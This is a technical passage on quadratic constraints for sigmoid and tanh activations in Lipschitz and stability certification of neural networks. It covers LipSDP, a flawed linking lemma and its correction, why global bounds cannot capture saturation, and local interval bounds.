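Much of the literature gives the sigmoid's slope range as [0, 1]. Fazlyab and colleagues list this range for DeepSDP. It also appears in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program that computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and in *ECLipsE* (2024) and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024). Newton and Papachristodoulou use [0, 1/4].

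The slope range [0, 1] is valid for the sigmoid, whose slopes all lie between 0 and 1/4, but it is four times wider than necessary. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) makes the stronger claim that the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant equals 1. This is incorrect because the paper defines the constant as the smallest valid number, although the upper bounds it computes from the value 1 remain valid. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* corrects the constant to 1/4, with a proof and a numerical search for the steepest point, and similarly corrects the constant for softmax from 1 to 1/2.

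The excess grows with depth. For one layer of neurons with slopes in [0, β], LipSDP certifies the Lipschitz bound L if some matrix T of multipliers makes the matrix with block rows

(−L²I, βW₀ᵀT) and (βTW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁)

negative semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. Dividing the first block row and column by β changes −L²I to −(L/β)²I and removes β everywhere else. The best L is therefore proportional to β, and using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the bound exactly four times larger. If each neuron has its own multiplier, the same rescaling works layer by layer, and the factor is 4 for every layer of neurons. With three layers the bound is 64 times larger than necessary, and with five it is 1,024 times larger. Rewriting the network with tanh first avoids this loss in software that assumes the range [0, 1], because 1 is the true maximum slope of tanh.

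The difference is visible even for a single neuron. The table gives the largest output that a sector about (0, 1/2) allows when the input lies between −r and r:

| | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector with upper slope 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Sector with upper slope 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| True maximum | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

For inputs in [−r, r] with r = 2, a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 2.5 and the correct slope of 1/4 gives y ≤ 1, while the sigmoid reaches only 0.881. Adding the output-range constraint y(1 − y) ≥ 0 caps every bound at 1, so the two slopes give the same bound at r = 2 and r = 4. At r = 1, a slope of 1 still allows an output of 1, while a slope of 1/4 allows at most 0.75.

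At r = 4, the sector with slope 1/4 allows outputs above 1, which the sigmoid never reaches. Newton and Papachristodoulou call this single sector very conservative and tighten it by using two sectors centred at other points on the curve.

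## Slope bounds and constraints that link neurons

A sector bound limits the slope of the line from one fixed centre to each point on a curve, while a slope bound limits the slope between any two points. The slope bound therefore excludes functions that swing up and down inside the sector, and it also lets a proof relate one neuron to another.

### The slope bound

An activation function φ satisfies the slope bound [a, b] if, for any two different inputs x and x′ with outputs y and y′,

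a ≤ (y − y′)/(x − x′) ≤ b.

Multiplying by (x − x′)² gives the quadratic form

((y − y′) − a(x − x′))(b(x − x′) − (y − y′)) ≥ 0.

By the mean value theorem, the ratio (y − y′)/(x − x′) equals the derivative of φ at some point between x and x′. The derivative lies in [0, 1] for tanh and in [0, 1/4] for the sigmoid, so these intervals are their slope bounds. As with the sector bounds, neither interval can be narrower if it must hold for all real inputs.

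The sigmoid needs no shift here, because its offset of 1/2 cancels in y − y′. For both functions, fixing any x′ in the slope bound gives a sector bound about the point (x′, y′), and x′ = 0 gives the sector bound about the centre.

### Two neurons on one curve

For a given network input, one neuron supplies only one point of the curve. A second neuron with the same activation function supplies another. If neurons i and j both use tanh, then for every network input

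(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The outputs are in the same order as the inputs and no further apart. Sector bounds cannot express this because each one involves only a single neuron.

Suppose two tanh neurons in the same layer receive u and u + 0.1, with u between −1 and 1, and the network returns y₂ − y₁. The sector bounds allow a result of 1.1, when u = 1, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1.1. The output-range constraint lowers this to 1. The linking constraint lowers it to 0.1, and the true maximum is about 0.0999. With d = y₂ − y₁, the proof is

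0.1 − d = 10·d(0.1 − d) + 10(d − 0.1)²,

where d(0.1 − d) ≥ 0 is the linking constraint and the last term is a square.

Neurons in different layers can also be linked. Let y₁ = tanh(u) and y₂ = tanh(y₁), again with u between −1 and 1. The sector bounds allow y₁ − y₂ to reach 1, at u = 1, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. The linking constraint excludes that point because it requires the second neuron to reduce its input by no more than the first neuron did, so a positive y₁ − y₂ can be at most u − y₁. Together, the inequalities allow a maximum of 0.5, at u = 1, y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0. The true maximum is about 0.12.

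Fazlyab and colleagues collect all these constraints into one matrix for use in DeepSDP. Let eᵢ be the column with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, give each pair of neurons a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and define

T = Σ λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, summed over all pairs i < j.

If x and y are the columns of all inputs and outputs, the weighted sum of the constraints is

(xᵀ, yᵀ) [−2abT, (a + b)T; (a + b)T, −2T] (x; y) ≥ 0.

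For tanh the four blocks are 0, T, T and −2T, which is the sector matrix with T in place of the diagonal matrix Λ. For the sigmoid they are 0, T/4, T/4 and −2T. With three neurons, T looks like this:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neuron 1** | λ₁₂ + λ₁₃ | −λ₁₂ | −λ₁₃ |
| **Neuron 2** | −λ₁₂ | λ₁₂ + λ₂₃ | −λ₂₃ |
| **Neuron 3** | −λ₁₃ | −λ₂₃ | λ₁₃ + λ₂₃ |

Every row of T sums to zero, so adding the same constant to every output leaves the linking constraints unchanged. The sigmoid's offset therefore cancels, and the matrix needs no entries for the 1 in (x, y, 1). However, the constraints would still hold if every output of a sigmoid layer were 100 higher for the same inputs, so a proof also needs a sector or output-range constraint to fix the overall level of the outputs.

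For functions that pass through the origin, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, add the sector constraints to the links and obtain yᵀQ(x − y) ≥ 0 with Q = Λ + T. They then allow Q to be non-symmetric, as long as its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and no row or column has a negative sum. With v = x − y, one of the additional constraints is

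y₁(v₁ − v₂) + y₂(v₂ − v₃) + y₃(v₃ − v₁) ≥ 0.

This inequality follows from the links between pairs, which force the y's and the v's into the same order, and a sum of products is largest when both lists are in the same order. However, the S-procedure cannot derive the new inequality from the old ones, because it is not a weighted sum of them plus a non-negative remainder. Supplying it separately can therefore tighten a bound, even though it excludes no additional points. According to Vahedi Noori and colleagues, these matrices Q give the largest class of such constraints that holds for every function through the origin with slopes between 0 and 1.

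### Constraints from odd symmetry

Tanh is also an odd function, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). If (xⱼ, yⱼ) lies on its curve, so does (−xⱼ, −yⱼ). Applying the slope bound to this mirrored point and (xᵢ, yᵢ) replaces the differences with sums:

(yᵢ + yⱼ)((xᵢ + xⱼ) − (yᵢ + yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This constraint helps when two neurons have nearly opposite inputs. If the inputs are u and 0.1 − u, with u between −1 and 1, it implies that y₁ + y₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The sector bounds and the difference constraint alone allow a sum of 1, for example at u = 1 with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.

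In matrix form, each pair contributes a multiple μᵢⱼ of (eᵢ + eⱼ)(eᵢ + eⱼ)ᵀ, whose off-diagonal entries are positive. Combining sector, difference and sum constraints puts the matrix

S = Λ + Σ λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ + Σ μᵢⱼ(eᵢ + eⱼ)(eᵢ + eⱼ)ᵀ

in place of T. Its off-diagonal entries are μᵢⱼ − λᵢⱼ and can have either sign. S can be any symmetric matrix in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

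The ReLU is not odd, and the sum constraint fails for it. Inputs 1 and −1 give outputs 1 and 0, so the left side is 1·(0 − 1) = −1. The sigmoid is symmetric about (0, 1/2) instead of the origin, since sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x). Its version is

(yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)((xᵢ + xⱼ)/4 − (yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)) ≥ 0.

Here the two offsets add up to 1 and do not cancel, so this constraint needs the 1 in the vector.

Control theory has a counterpart, the Zames–Falb multipliers, which link the values of one component at different times. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020) also notes that odd functions allow a wider class of multipliers. *Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds* (2020) states that the theorem for odd functions does not apply to functions that are only approximately odd, and proves an intermediate result for them.

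### The number of multipliers

A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, each with its own multiplier. Six layers of 64 neurons therefore need 73,536 multipliers for the difference constraints, compared with 384 for the sector bounds. Adding the sum constraints for tanh doubles the 73,536 to 147,072.

Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the links for this reason and to keep the problem sparse. A sector constraint involves a neuron's output and its input, which depends only on the layer before. The large matrix in the semidefinite program then has nonzero blocks only for neighbouring layers, and a solver can replace the condition on it with conditions on smaller matrices. A link between a neuron in layer 1 and one in layer 5 adds nonzero blocks far from the diagonal and destroys this structure.

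In experiments with ReLU networks, Fazlyab and colleagues found that removing the links within a layer did not reduce accuracy, but that links between layers tightened the bounds considerably, especially in deep networks. They also found that most links were redundant, and left open how to choose the useful ones in advance. The links between layers destroy sparsity, and they make up 61,440 of the 73,536 pairs in the network with 384 neurons. Links within a layer can still matter in particular networks, as in the example of the neurons with inputs u and u + 0.1.

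### Sensitivity and the missing biases

So far, all neurons have belonged to one run of the network. The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, requires two runs. Let u and u′ be two network inputs and write Δ for the difference between the runs. In a network with two layers of neurons,

Δx₁ = W₀Δu, Δx₂ = W₁Δy₁, Δf = W₂Δy₂.

The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel. Each neuron gives two points on the curve, one per run, and for tanh the slope bound between them is Δy(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0. LipSDP combines these inequalities, with one multiplier per neuron, to prove |Δf| ≤ L|Δu|.

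The biases cancel in this argument, as Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the matrix condition for any number of layers, and that condition contains only the weights, the multipliers and the bound.

As a result, a certificate for one set of biases is also a certificate for every other set with the same weights. The certified L can therefore never be smaller than the largest true Lipschitz constant that any choice of biases produces. Biases, however, are what push neurons into saturation. Consider

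f(u) = tanh(u + b) + tanh(u − b).

With b = 0, f(u) = 2·tanh(u), and the Lipschitz constant is 2. With b = 5, the two steep parts of the curve are so far apart that the true constant is almost exactly 1. LipSDP returns 2 in both cases. If b = 5 and the inputs stay between −1 and 1, both neurons are saturated and the slope of f is always below 0.0014, so the bound of 2 is more than 1,400 times too large. Getting a tighter bound from the biases requires local slope bounds, which hold only on the range of inputs that a neuron actually receives.

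The cancellation is useful in feedback loops. A loop is often easiest to analyse around its equilibrium, but Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, point out that biases can move or remove the equilibrium. They therefore prove that the distance between two trajectories of the loop shrinks, which doesn't require knowing the equilibrium. The full semidefinite condition grows with the number of neurons, so they derive a reduced one whose size depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the depth.

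### Links fail between two runs

It is tempting to add links between neurons here too. Fazlyab and colleagues did so in the paper that introduced LipSDP. Its first lemma states that the inequality with the matrix T also holds when the differences Δx and Δy between two runs replace x and y. For tanh and a pair of neurons, this would mean

(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)((Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This inequality is false, and one saturated neuron is enough to show it:

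| | Input moves | Δx | Δy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Neuron 2 | from 10 to 11.1 | 1.1 | about 0.000000004 |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | | −0.1 | 0.76 |

Neuron 2's input changes more than neuron 1's, but its output barely changes because it is already on the flat part of the curve. The left side of the inequality is about 0.76·(−0.1 − 0.76), or −0.66. Each neuron still satisfies its own slope constraint, Δy(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0.

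The mistake is in the last step of the lemma's proof. Fazlyab and colleagues describe each neuron by a shifted function that maps the change in its input to the change in its output. For a tanh neuron that starts at s, this function is tanh(s + Δx) − tanh(s). Every such function passes through the origin and has slopes between 0 and 1. The last step applies the result for neurons that share one activation function, but the shifted functions differ whenever the starting points differ. The function for s = 0 is tanh itself, while the function for s = 10 is almost zero for every positive change. In general, the points (Δx₁, Δy₁) and (Δx₂, Δy₂) lie on two different curves, so the slope bound does not apply to the line between them.

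Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, published the correction. Their counterexample is a network with one input and two tanh neurons, which simplifies to

f(u) = tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1) − 0.5.

The network differs from the cosine by at most 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant was estimated at about 1. A direct calculation of the steepest slope gives about 0.93. LipSDP with constraints that link neurons nevertheless certifies any L, however small, as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

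In their network, W₀ is the column (−1, −1), W₁ is the row (−1, 1), and the biases of the two neurons are −1 and 1. With λ₁₂ = 1, T has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Then W₀ᵀT = (0, 0) and W₁ᵀW₁ = T, so the matrix in the LipSDP condition has diagonal blocks −L² and −2T + T = −T, and zeros elsewhere. It is negative semidefinite for every L, including L = 0, which would mean that the network is constant. This happens because both neurons always receive the same change in input, and the false link then forces the same change in output. The network returns the difference between the two outputs plus a constant, so the changes would cancel. In reality, the neurons respond differently because their biases place them on different parts of the curve.

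Pauli and colleagues also disprove the lemma for the ReLU, using one neuron whose input moves from −1.5 to 0 and another whose input moves from 0 to 1. For these inputs, the expression that should be non-negative under the lemma equals −3. The paper gives −2, but either value disproves the lemma.

Their repair makes T diagonal, with one non-negative multiplier per neuron and none linking neurons. Two of the three versions of LipSDP already had this form, one with a multiplier per neuron and one with a multiplier per layer, so they remain valid. For a single layer of 3,000 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues report times of 735 seconds with a multiplier per neuron and 473 seconds with one per layer. Their comparison with other methods on classifiers of handwritten digits used only these two versions, so it is unaffected.

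The third version, with links, appeared to be the most accurate. Fazlyab and colleagues observed that its bounds almost equaled a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. Such agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because in the counterexample the product W₁W₀ is 0 and the version with links also returns 0, while the true constant is about 0.93.

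Later work mostly uses the corrected form. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states the two-run constraint for diagonal matrices only, as do Wang and colleagues. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) uses the same multiplier for all neurons. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* also gives the diagonal version, but credits the 2019 lemma without mentioning the error.

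One valid way to link neurons across two runs is to treat the runs as one network with 2n neurons. All 2n points (x, y) lie on the same tanh curve, so the original linking constraint holds for each of the n(2n − 1) pairs. But this constraint involves the inputs themselves, not just their changes between runs. The difference between the inputs of two different neurons includes the difference between their biases, so the proof depends on the biases again. For the network with 384 neurons, this method needs 294,528 multipliers.

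## Why global bounds cannot use saturation

For inputs near zero, LipSDP greatly overestimated the sensitivity of tanh(u + 5) + tanh(u − 5), because its slope bound has to hold for every input, including those on the steep part of the curve. Sector bounds and constraints that link neurons have the same weakness. A proof that uses only these inequalities cannot exploit the flat parts of tanh, because functions without flat parts also satisfy them.

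### Putting a line in place of tanh

A certificate holds for every function that satisfies the inequalities it uses. As shown earlier, every line y = dx with d from 0 to 1 satisfies the sector bound of tanh.

The lines satisfy the other constraints too. On one of them, two inputs that differ by Δx have outputs that differ by d·Δx, so

Δy(Δx − Δy) = d(1 − d)(Δx)² ≥ 0,

which is the slope bound. A link between two neurons is the same inequality applied to their two inputs, so it holds as well. The sum constraints that tanh satisfies because it is odd also hold, because a line through the origin is odd too.

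Anything the certificate proves about the tanh network must therefore also hold when every tanh is replaced by y = dx. With d = 1, the network becomes a linear map plus a constant. LipSDP, for example, cannot certify a sensitivity below the norm of W₂W₁W₀, the product of the weight matrices, even if the biases push every neuron far into saturation.

*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) writes tanh exactly as a multiplication, y = Δ·x, with the gain Δ = tanh(x)/x, and Δ = 1 at x = 0. The gain always lies between 0 and 1 and falls steadily as x moves away from zero, which is how saturation appears in this form. The sector bound keeps the limits 0 and 1 but not how the gain depends on x.

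Slope bounds and links are stricter than sector bounds, because they force all the neurons onto one increasing curve. But that curve can still be the opposite of tanh. The function x − tanh(x) is odd, and its slope is tanh²(x), which lies between 0 and 1, so it satisfies all the same constraints. It is flat near the origin and steep far out:

| Input x | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
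| Gain of tanh(x) | 0.997 | 0.762 | 0.332 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Gain of x − tanh(x) | 0.003 | 0.238 | 0.668 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

Replacing y with x − y leaves both the product y(x − y) and the slope bound unchanged. These constraints therefore cannot distinguish a function that levels off from one whose slope approaches 1 for large inputs.

### A bounded system without a proof

The effect is easiest to see in a feedback loop, where errors accumulate. Consider the recursion

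x⁺ = x/2 + tanh(x),

where x is the current state and x⁺ is the state one step later. If |x| ≤ 2, then |x⁺| is at most 1 + tanh(2), or about 1.96, so a state that starts between −2 and 2 stays there forever. The origin is an equilibrium but an unstable one, because the slope of the right side there is 3/2. Small states grow until they approach 1.915 or −1.915, where tanh(x) = x/2.

With y = x in place of tanh, the recursion becomes x⁺ = 1.5x. Starting both versions at 0.1 gives:

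| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tanh(x) | 0.1 | 0.693 | 1.732 | 1.914 |
| With y = x | 0.1 | 0.759 | 5.77 | 332.5 |

No proof that uses only the sector and slope bounds can show that the tanh states stay bounded, because it would also show that 0.1·1.5ᵏ stays bounded as k grows, which is false. Choosing different multipliers, using a more complicated function of the state, or analyzing many steps at once does not help.

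With x − tanh(x) as the activation, the recursion becomes x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x). States between −1.915 and 1.915 then decay to zero, and states beyond ±1.915 grow without limit. In the real system, nonzero states inside that range grow in magnitude and states outside it shrink, yet a certificate would have to cover both systems.

Control engineers use lines in this way to find the limit of what a proof can show. Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, describe the Nyquist gain, the smallest linear gain that makes the loop unstable. No proof that relies on slope bounds can show stability beyond that gain. For the recursion x⁺ = x/2 + w·tanh(x) with positive w, the line y = x gives a growth factor of 1/2 + w, so the limit is w = 1/2. The example above exceeds this limit, with w = 1.

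Keeping slopes below the Nyquist gain does not guarantee stability either. Kalman conjectured that if a loop is stable for every linear gain in [0, k], it is stable for every function with slopes in that range. The conjecture is false, and Seiler and Carrasco give a method for constructing counterexamples. For each of six systems from earlier work, they found a function with all slopes below the Nyquist gain that keeps the loop oscillating forever.

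La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove the matrix version for recurrent networks with many neurons in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*. They show that the global sector condition can succeed only if the system is stable both with every activation at zero gain and with every activation at full gain.

### Links between time steps

A recursion uses the same neuron repeatedly, so linking the neuron's values at different times might help. Zames–Falb multipliers do this. *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Turner, 2021) derives them from an inequality that holds for every increasing function through the origin whose output is at most a fixed multiple of its input. Let x(t) be the function's input over time and y(t) its output. Then for any delay τ, positive or negative, the total of x(t)·y(t) over all time is at least the total of x(t − τ)·y(t). If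 the function is also odd, the first total is at least the absolute value of the second.

For y = x, the inequality reduces to the fact that a signal correlates with itself at least as strongly as with a delayed copy, which is true of any signal with finite total energy. The version for functions with slopes between 0 and 1 also holds for y = x, which is odd and increasing with slope exactly 1. Every Zames–Falb multiplier that is valid for tanh is therefore valid for y = x. None of them can prove the recursion bounded, because the same proof would apply to x⁺ = 1.5x, which is unbounded.

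These multipliers help exclude other functions in the sector, such as those that swing up and down, but they cannot exclude the lines.

### The output range

There is an obvious objection to all this. The output-range constraint

1 − y² ≥ 0

is a global bound too, and the line y = x violates it as soon as |x| exceeds 1. Every other line except y = 0 violates it further out.

An output y between l and h satisfies (y − l)(h − y) ≥ 0, which becomes y(1 − y) ≥ 0 for the sigmoid. With respect to (x, y, 1), the matrix for tanh has 0, −1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix for the sigmoid has −1 in the middle of the diagonal, 1/2 in the two entries that pair y with 1, and zeros elsewhere. The constraint adds one multiplier per neuron. It involves only the neuron's own output, so it creates no new connections between layers.

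The quadratic inequality 1 − y² ≥ 0 describes the same interval as the two linear inequalities 1 − y ≥ 0 and 1 + y ≥ 0, but the S-procedure can do more with it. Proving that the next state stays between −2 and 2 means showing that 4 − (x/2 + y)² is non-negative. Subtracting a multiple of 1 − y² can remove the −y² term in this expression. Subtracting multiples of 1 − y and 1 + y leaves that term in place, so the remainder is negative for large y.

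With the quadratic form, the proof for the recursion is one line:

4 − (x/2 + y)² = ½(4 − x²) + 2(1 − y²) + (x/2 − y)².

Both sides equal 4 − x²/4 − xy − y². The multipliers on the right are 1/2 and 2, and the remainder is a square. If |x| ≤ 2, all three terms on the right are therefore non-negative, so |x⁺| ≤ 2.

The identity also covers states that start outside the interval. Since the last two terms are never negative, it gives

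(x⁺)² − 4 ≤ ½(x² − 4).

The amount by which the squared state exceeds 4 at least halves at every step. If the state starts at 10, this excess starts at 96 and is below 0.1 after ten steps, so |x| is then at most about 2.02.

The interval is also nearly as small as it can be. The true recursion keeps the states between −r and r for every r from 1.915 upward. With the sector bound and the output range, we can prove this only for r of at least 2, and 2 is about 4 percent larger than 1.915. If r is between 1 and 2, the pair x = r, y = 1 satisfies both constraints and leads to r/2 + 1, which is larger than r.

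This proof does not use the sector or slope bound, so it holds for any function with outputs between −1 and 1, including the sine. It works because the rest of the recursion, x⁺ = x/2, shrinks the state. The same reasoning shows that if |a| < 1, the state of x⁺ = ax + w·tanh(x) converges to the interval |x| ≤ |w|/(1 − |a|).

Some recurrent networks get their boundedness in the same way. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, study a network in which each entry of the state follows the rule

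h⁺ = f·tanh(h) + i·g.

Here f and i are sigmoid outputs, called gates because they control how much of another signal passes through, and g is a tanh output. Each product has absolute value below 1, so the new state lies between −2 and 2. This bound holds for any weights and inputs, and its proof uses only the ranges of the two activation functions.

### Capped outputs and pinned outputs

The output range excludes the lines but still misses most of what saturation means. For a positive input x, the sector bound and the output range together allow every output from 0 up to x or 1, whichever is smaller:

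| Input x | tanh(x) | Allowed outputs | Allowed above tanh(x) | Allowed below tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0 to 1 | 0.238 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0 to 1 | 0.036 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0 to 1 | about 0.000000004 | 1.000 |

At x = 10, tanh equals 1 to eight decimal places, but the constraints still allow any output from 0 to 1. As the input grows, the upper limit becomes almost exact, while the lower limit stays at 0 and the true output moves further from it. The constraints therefore ensure that the output cannot exceed 1, but not that it stays close to 1 while the input is large.

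Adding the slope bound, the links and odd symmetry does not fix this. Consider an odd function that equals 0 for inputs from 0 to 9.5, rises with slope 1 to reach 1 at 10.5, and then stays at 1. It satisfies the sector bound, the slope bound, the sum constraints and the output range. At x = 10, its output is 0.5 and its slope is 1, while the slope of tanh there is about 0.000000008. A certificate built on all of these global constraints must also hold for a network of such functions, which are steepest where tanh is nearly flat. For tanh networks, Khalife and colleagues found that the sector bound and output range alone gave output intervals 38.7 to 94.8 percent wider than quadratics fitted to the curve did.

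The argument does not apply to every inequality that holds on the whole line. It covers the ones that contain only general facts about tanh, such as its steepest slope and its limits. The sector bound about the point (3, tanh(3)) is also global:

(y − tanh(3))((x − 3) − (y − tanh(3))) ≥ 0 for every real x.

At x = 10 the constraint forces y to be at least 0.995, which excludes the function that switches on late. It can do this because it contains a number taken from the flat part of the curve. It still allows values up to about 7.995 at x = 10, so a proof would also need the output range to cap the output.

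### Properties that need a pinned output

The activation's bounded output is enough to prove upper limits, for example that a controller's command never exceeds a fixed size, or that a loop's states stay bounded if the rest of the loop shrinks them. It also keeps output bounds from growing with depth, because each layer's outputs stay in the same range whatever the earlier layers do.

Showing that a neuron stays on does not prove that its output is large enough. Suppose a controller must brake with at least 90 percent of full force whenever a sensor reading exceeds 3, and the braking force, as a fraction of full force, is tanh of the reading. The controller meets this requirement, since tanh(3) is about 0.995. The generic global constraints cannot be used to prove that it does, because they also allow a force of 0 at every reading.

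Insensitivity is another such property. Adding the output range as a constraint does not lower the sensitivity bound of 2 for tanh(u + 5) + tanh(u − 5), because an odd function that rises from 0 at 4.5 to 1 at 5.5 satisfies all the generic constraints. Replacing tanh with this function makes the sum equal 2u for u between −0.5 and 0.5.

How much this matters depends on whether the neurons saturate. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) computed sensitivity bounds for networks that predict the levels in a system of tanks. For short input sequences, their global slope bounds gave a result about 1 percent above the highest sensitivity found by sampling and search. The true value lies between the two, so using saturation could have tightened the bound by at most about 1 percent. For longer sequences the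 gap was about 30 percent, but tightening the slopes with known input ranges helped only modestly.

Proofs that a system settles at a particular state also need more than a cap. In the recursion x⁺ = x/2 + tanh(x), every positive starting state converges to 1.915. The function that equals x/2 for |x| ≤ 2 and stays at ±1 beyond satisfies the same generic constraints as tanh. If it replaces tanh, every state between −2 and 2 is an equilibrium, so different starting states in that range stay apart. These constraints therefore cannot prove that the tanh recursion converges.

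De Carli and colleagues studied a network whose states are bounded for any weights, but they needed a condition on the weights to prove that two copies with different starting states and the same inputs converge. The condition uses 1/4, the sigmoid's steepest slope, as the sensitivity of every gate, even a saturated one. The networks they trained consistently violated it, though copies of those networks may still converge because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They then removed the connections from the state to the gates within each layer and proved convergence for all weights.

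A verifier can save a lot of computation when it can prove that some neurons' outputs barely vary. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, noticed that many sigmoid neurons output values very close to 0 or 1 on a given image. They remove these neurons during verification, one layer at a time, and account for them in the next layer's biases. For example, a neuron whose output lies between 0.995 and 1 and feeds the next layer with weight 3 contributes between 2.985 and 3. With only the global range from 0 to 1, the contribution could be anywhere from 0 to 3, an interval 200 times as wide.

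Ladner and Althoff tested a network with six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, changing each pixel of an image by at most 0.001. They removed every neuron whose output provably stayed within 0.01 of 0 or 1. On average only 28 percent of the neurons remained, and the reduced networks were still accurate enough to verify all 100 images. With changes of up to 0.005, 37 percent remained and the method verified 99 images. To find the removable neurons, they first compute an interval for each neuron's input from the set of allowed images, and no global bound contains this information.

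## Local bounds when a neuron's input range is known

Ladner and Althoff could remove saturated neurons because they first computed a range for each neuron's input. The same range tightens the quadratic constraints, since a bound that only has to hold for inputs between l and h can use the shape of the curve on that interval, including its flat parts.

### The sector on an interval

A sector bound about the origin limits the gain tanh(x)/x. The gain is the average slope of tanh between 0 and x, so it falls as x moves away from zero in either direction. On any interval it is therefore largest at the point nearest zero and smallest at the point furthest from zero. Writing g(x) for the gain, with g(0) = 1, the tightest sector [a, b] on the interval [l, h] is:

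| Position of the interval | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ l ≤ h | g(h) | g(l) |
| l ≤ h ≤ 0 | g(l) | g(h) |
| l < 0 < h | the smaller of g(l) and g(h) | 1 |

For tanh with inputs between −2 and 2, the lower slope is tanh(2)/2, or about 0.482, so the sector is [0.482, 1]. At x = 1, this sector allows outputs from 0.482 to 1, while the global sector allows 0 to 1. *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates local sectors with this example but uses the global sector in its monitor, because the monitor has to work for every input.

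Fazlyab and colleagues give a formula that merges the first two rows of the table and always takes a from the upper end of the interval. For [−5, −3] it gives a = 0.332 and b = 0.200, swapping the two bounds. The quadratic constraint is unaffected, because (y − ax)(bx − y) has the same value when a and b are swapped. But a program that simplifies the sector by replacing a with 0 would use [0, 0.200], which excludes the true output at x = −3.

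The local sector alone can't improve the upper limit on the output. On [−1, 1] it is [0.761, 1], which still contains the point x = 1, y = 1. But tanh is increasing, so its outputs lie between tanh(l) and tanh(h), and

(y − tanh(l))(tanh(h) − y) ≥ 0.

For inputs in [−1, 1], this gives 0.581 − y² ≥ 0, which proves the requirement |y| ≤ 0.8 for the one-neuron network. The global constraints could not prove it. The method also works on half-infinite intervals. In the braking example, a sensor reading of at least 3 gives a force between 0.995 and 1, which proves the 90 percent requirement.

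The input range gives a third constraint, (x − l)(h − x) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that it can be included in the same way as the output range.

For the sigmoid, the same formulas apply to the shifted output z = y − 1/2. Since z = tanh(x/2)/2, the ratio z/x equals g(x/2)/4. The local sector about (0, 1/2) on [l, h] is therefore a quarter of the tanh sector on [l/2, h/2]. For inputs between −4 and 4 it is [0.1205, 0.25], or

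(y − 1/2 − 0.1205x)(1/2 + x/4 − y) ≥ 0.

The sigmoid's output range on that interval is 0.018 to 0.982.

### The slope on an interval

The slope bounds on an interval are the smallest and largest values of the derivative there. For tanh, the derivative 1 − tanh²(x) falls as |x| grows, so the lower bound is the derivative at the endpoint further from zero. The upper bound is the derivative at the endpoint nearer zero, or 1 if the interval contains zero.

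*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) correctly defines the upper bound as the largest derivative on the interval, but its explicit formula for tanh always uses the end nearer zero, which is wrong when zero lies inside the interval. On [−2, 2] the formula gives 0.071 for both bounds, which would make tanh a straight line there, but its slope at zero is 1. The paper's formula for the sigmoid always uses the global maximum of 1/4, which is valid but about 100 times larger than necessary on [6, 10].

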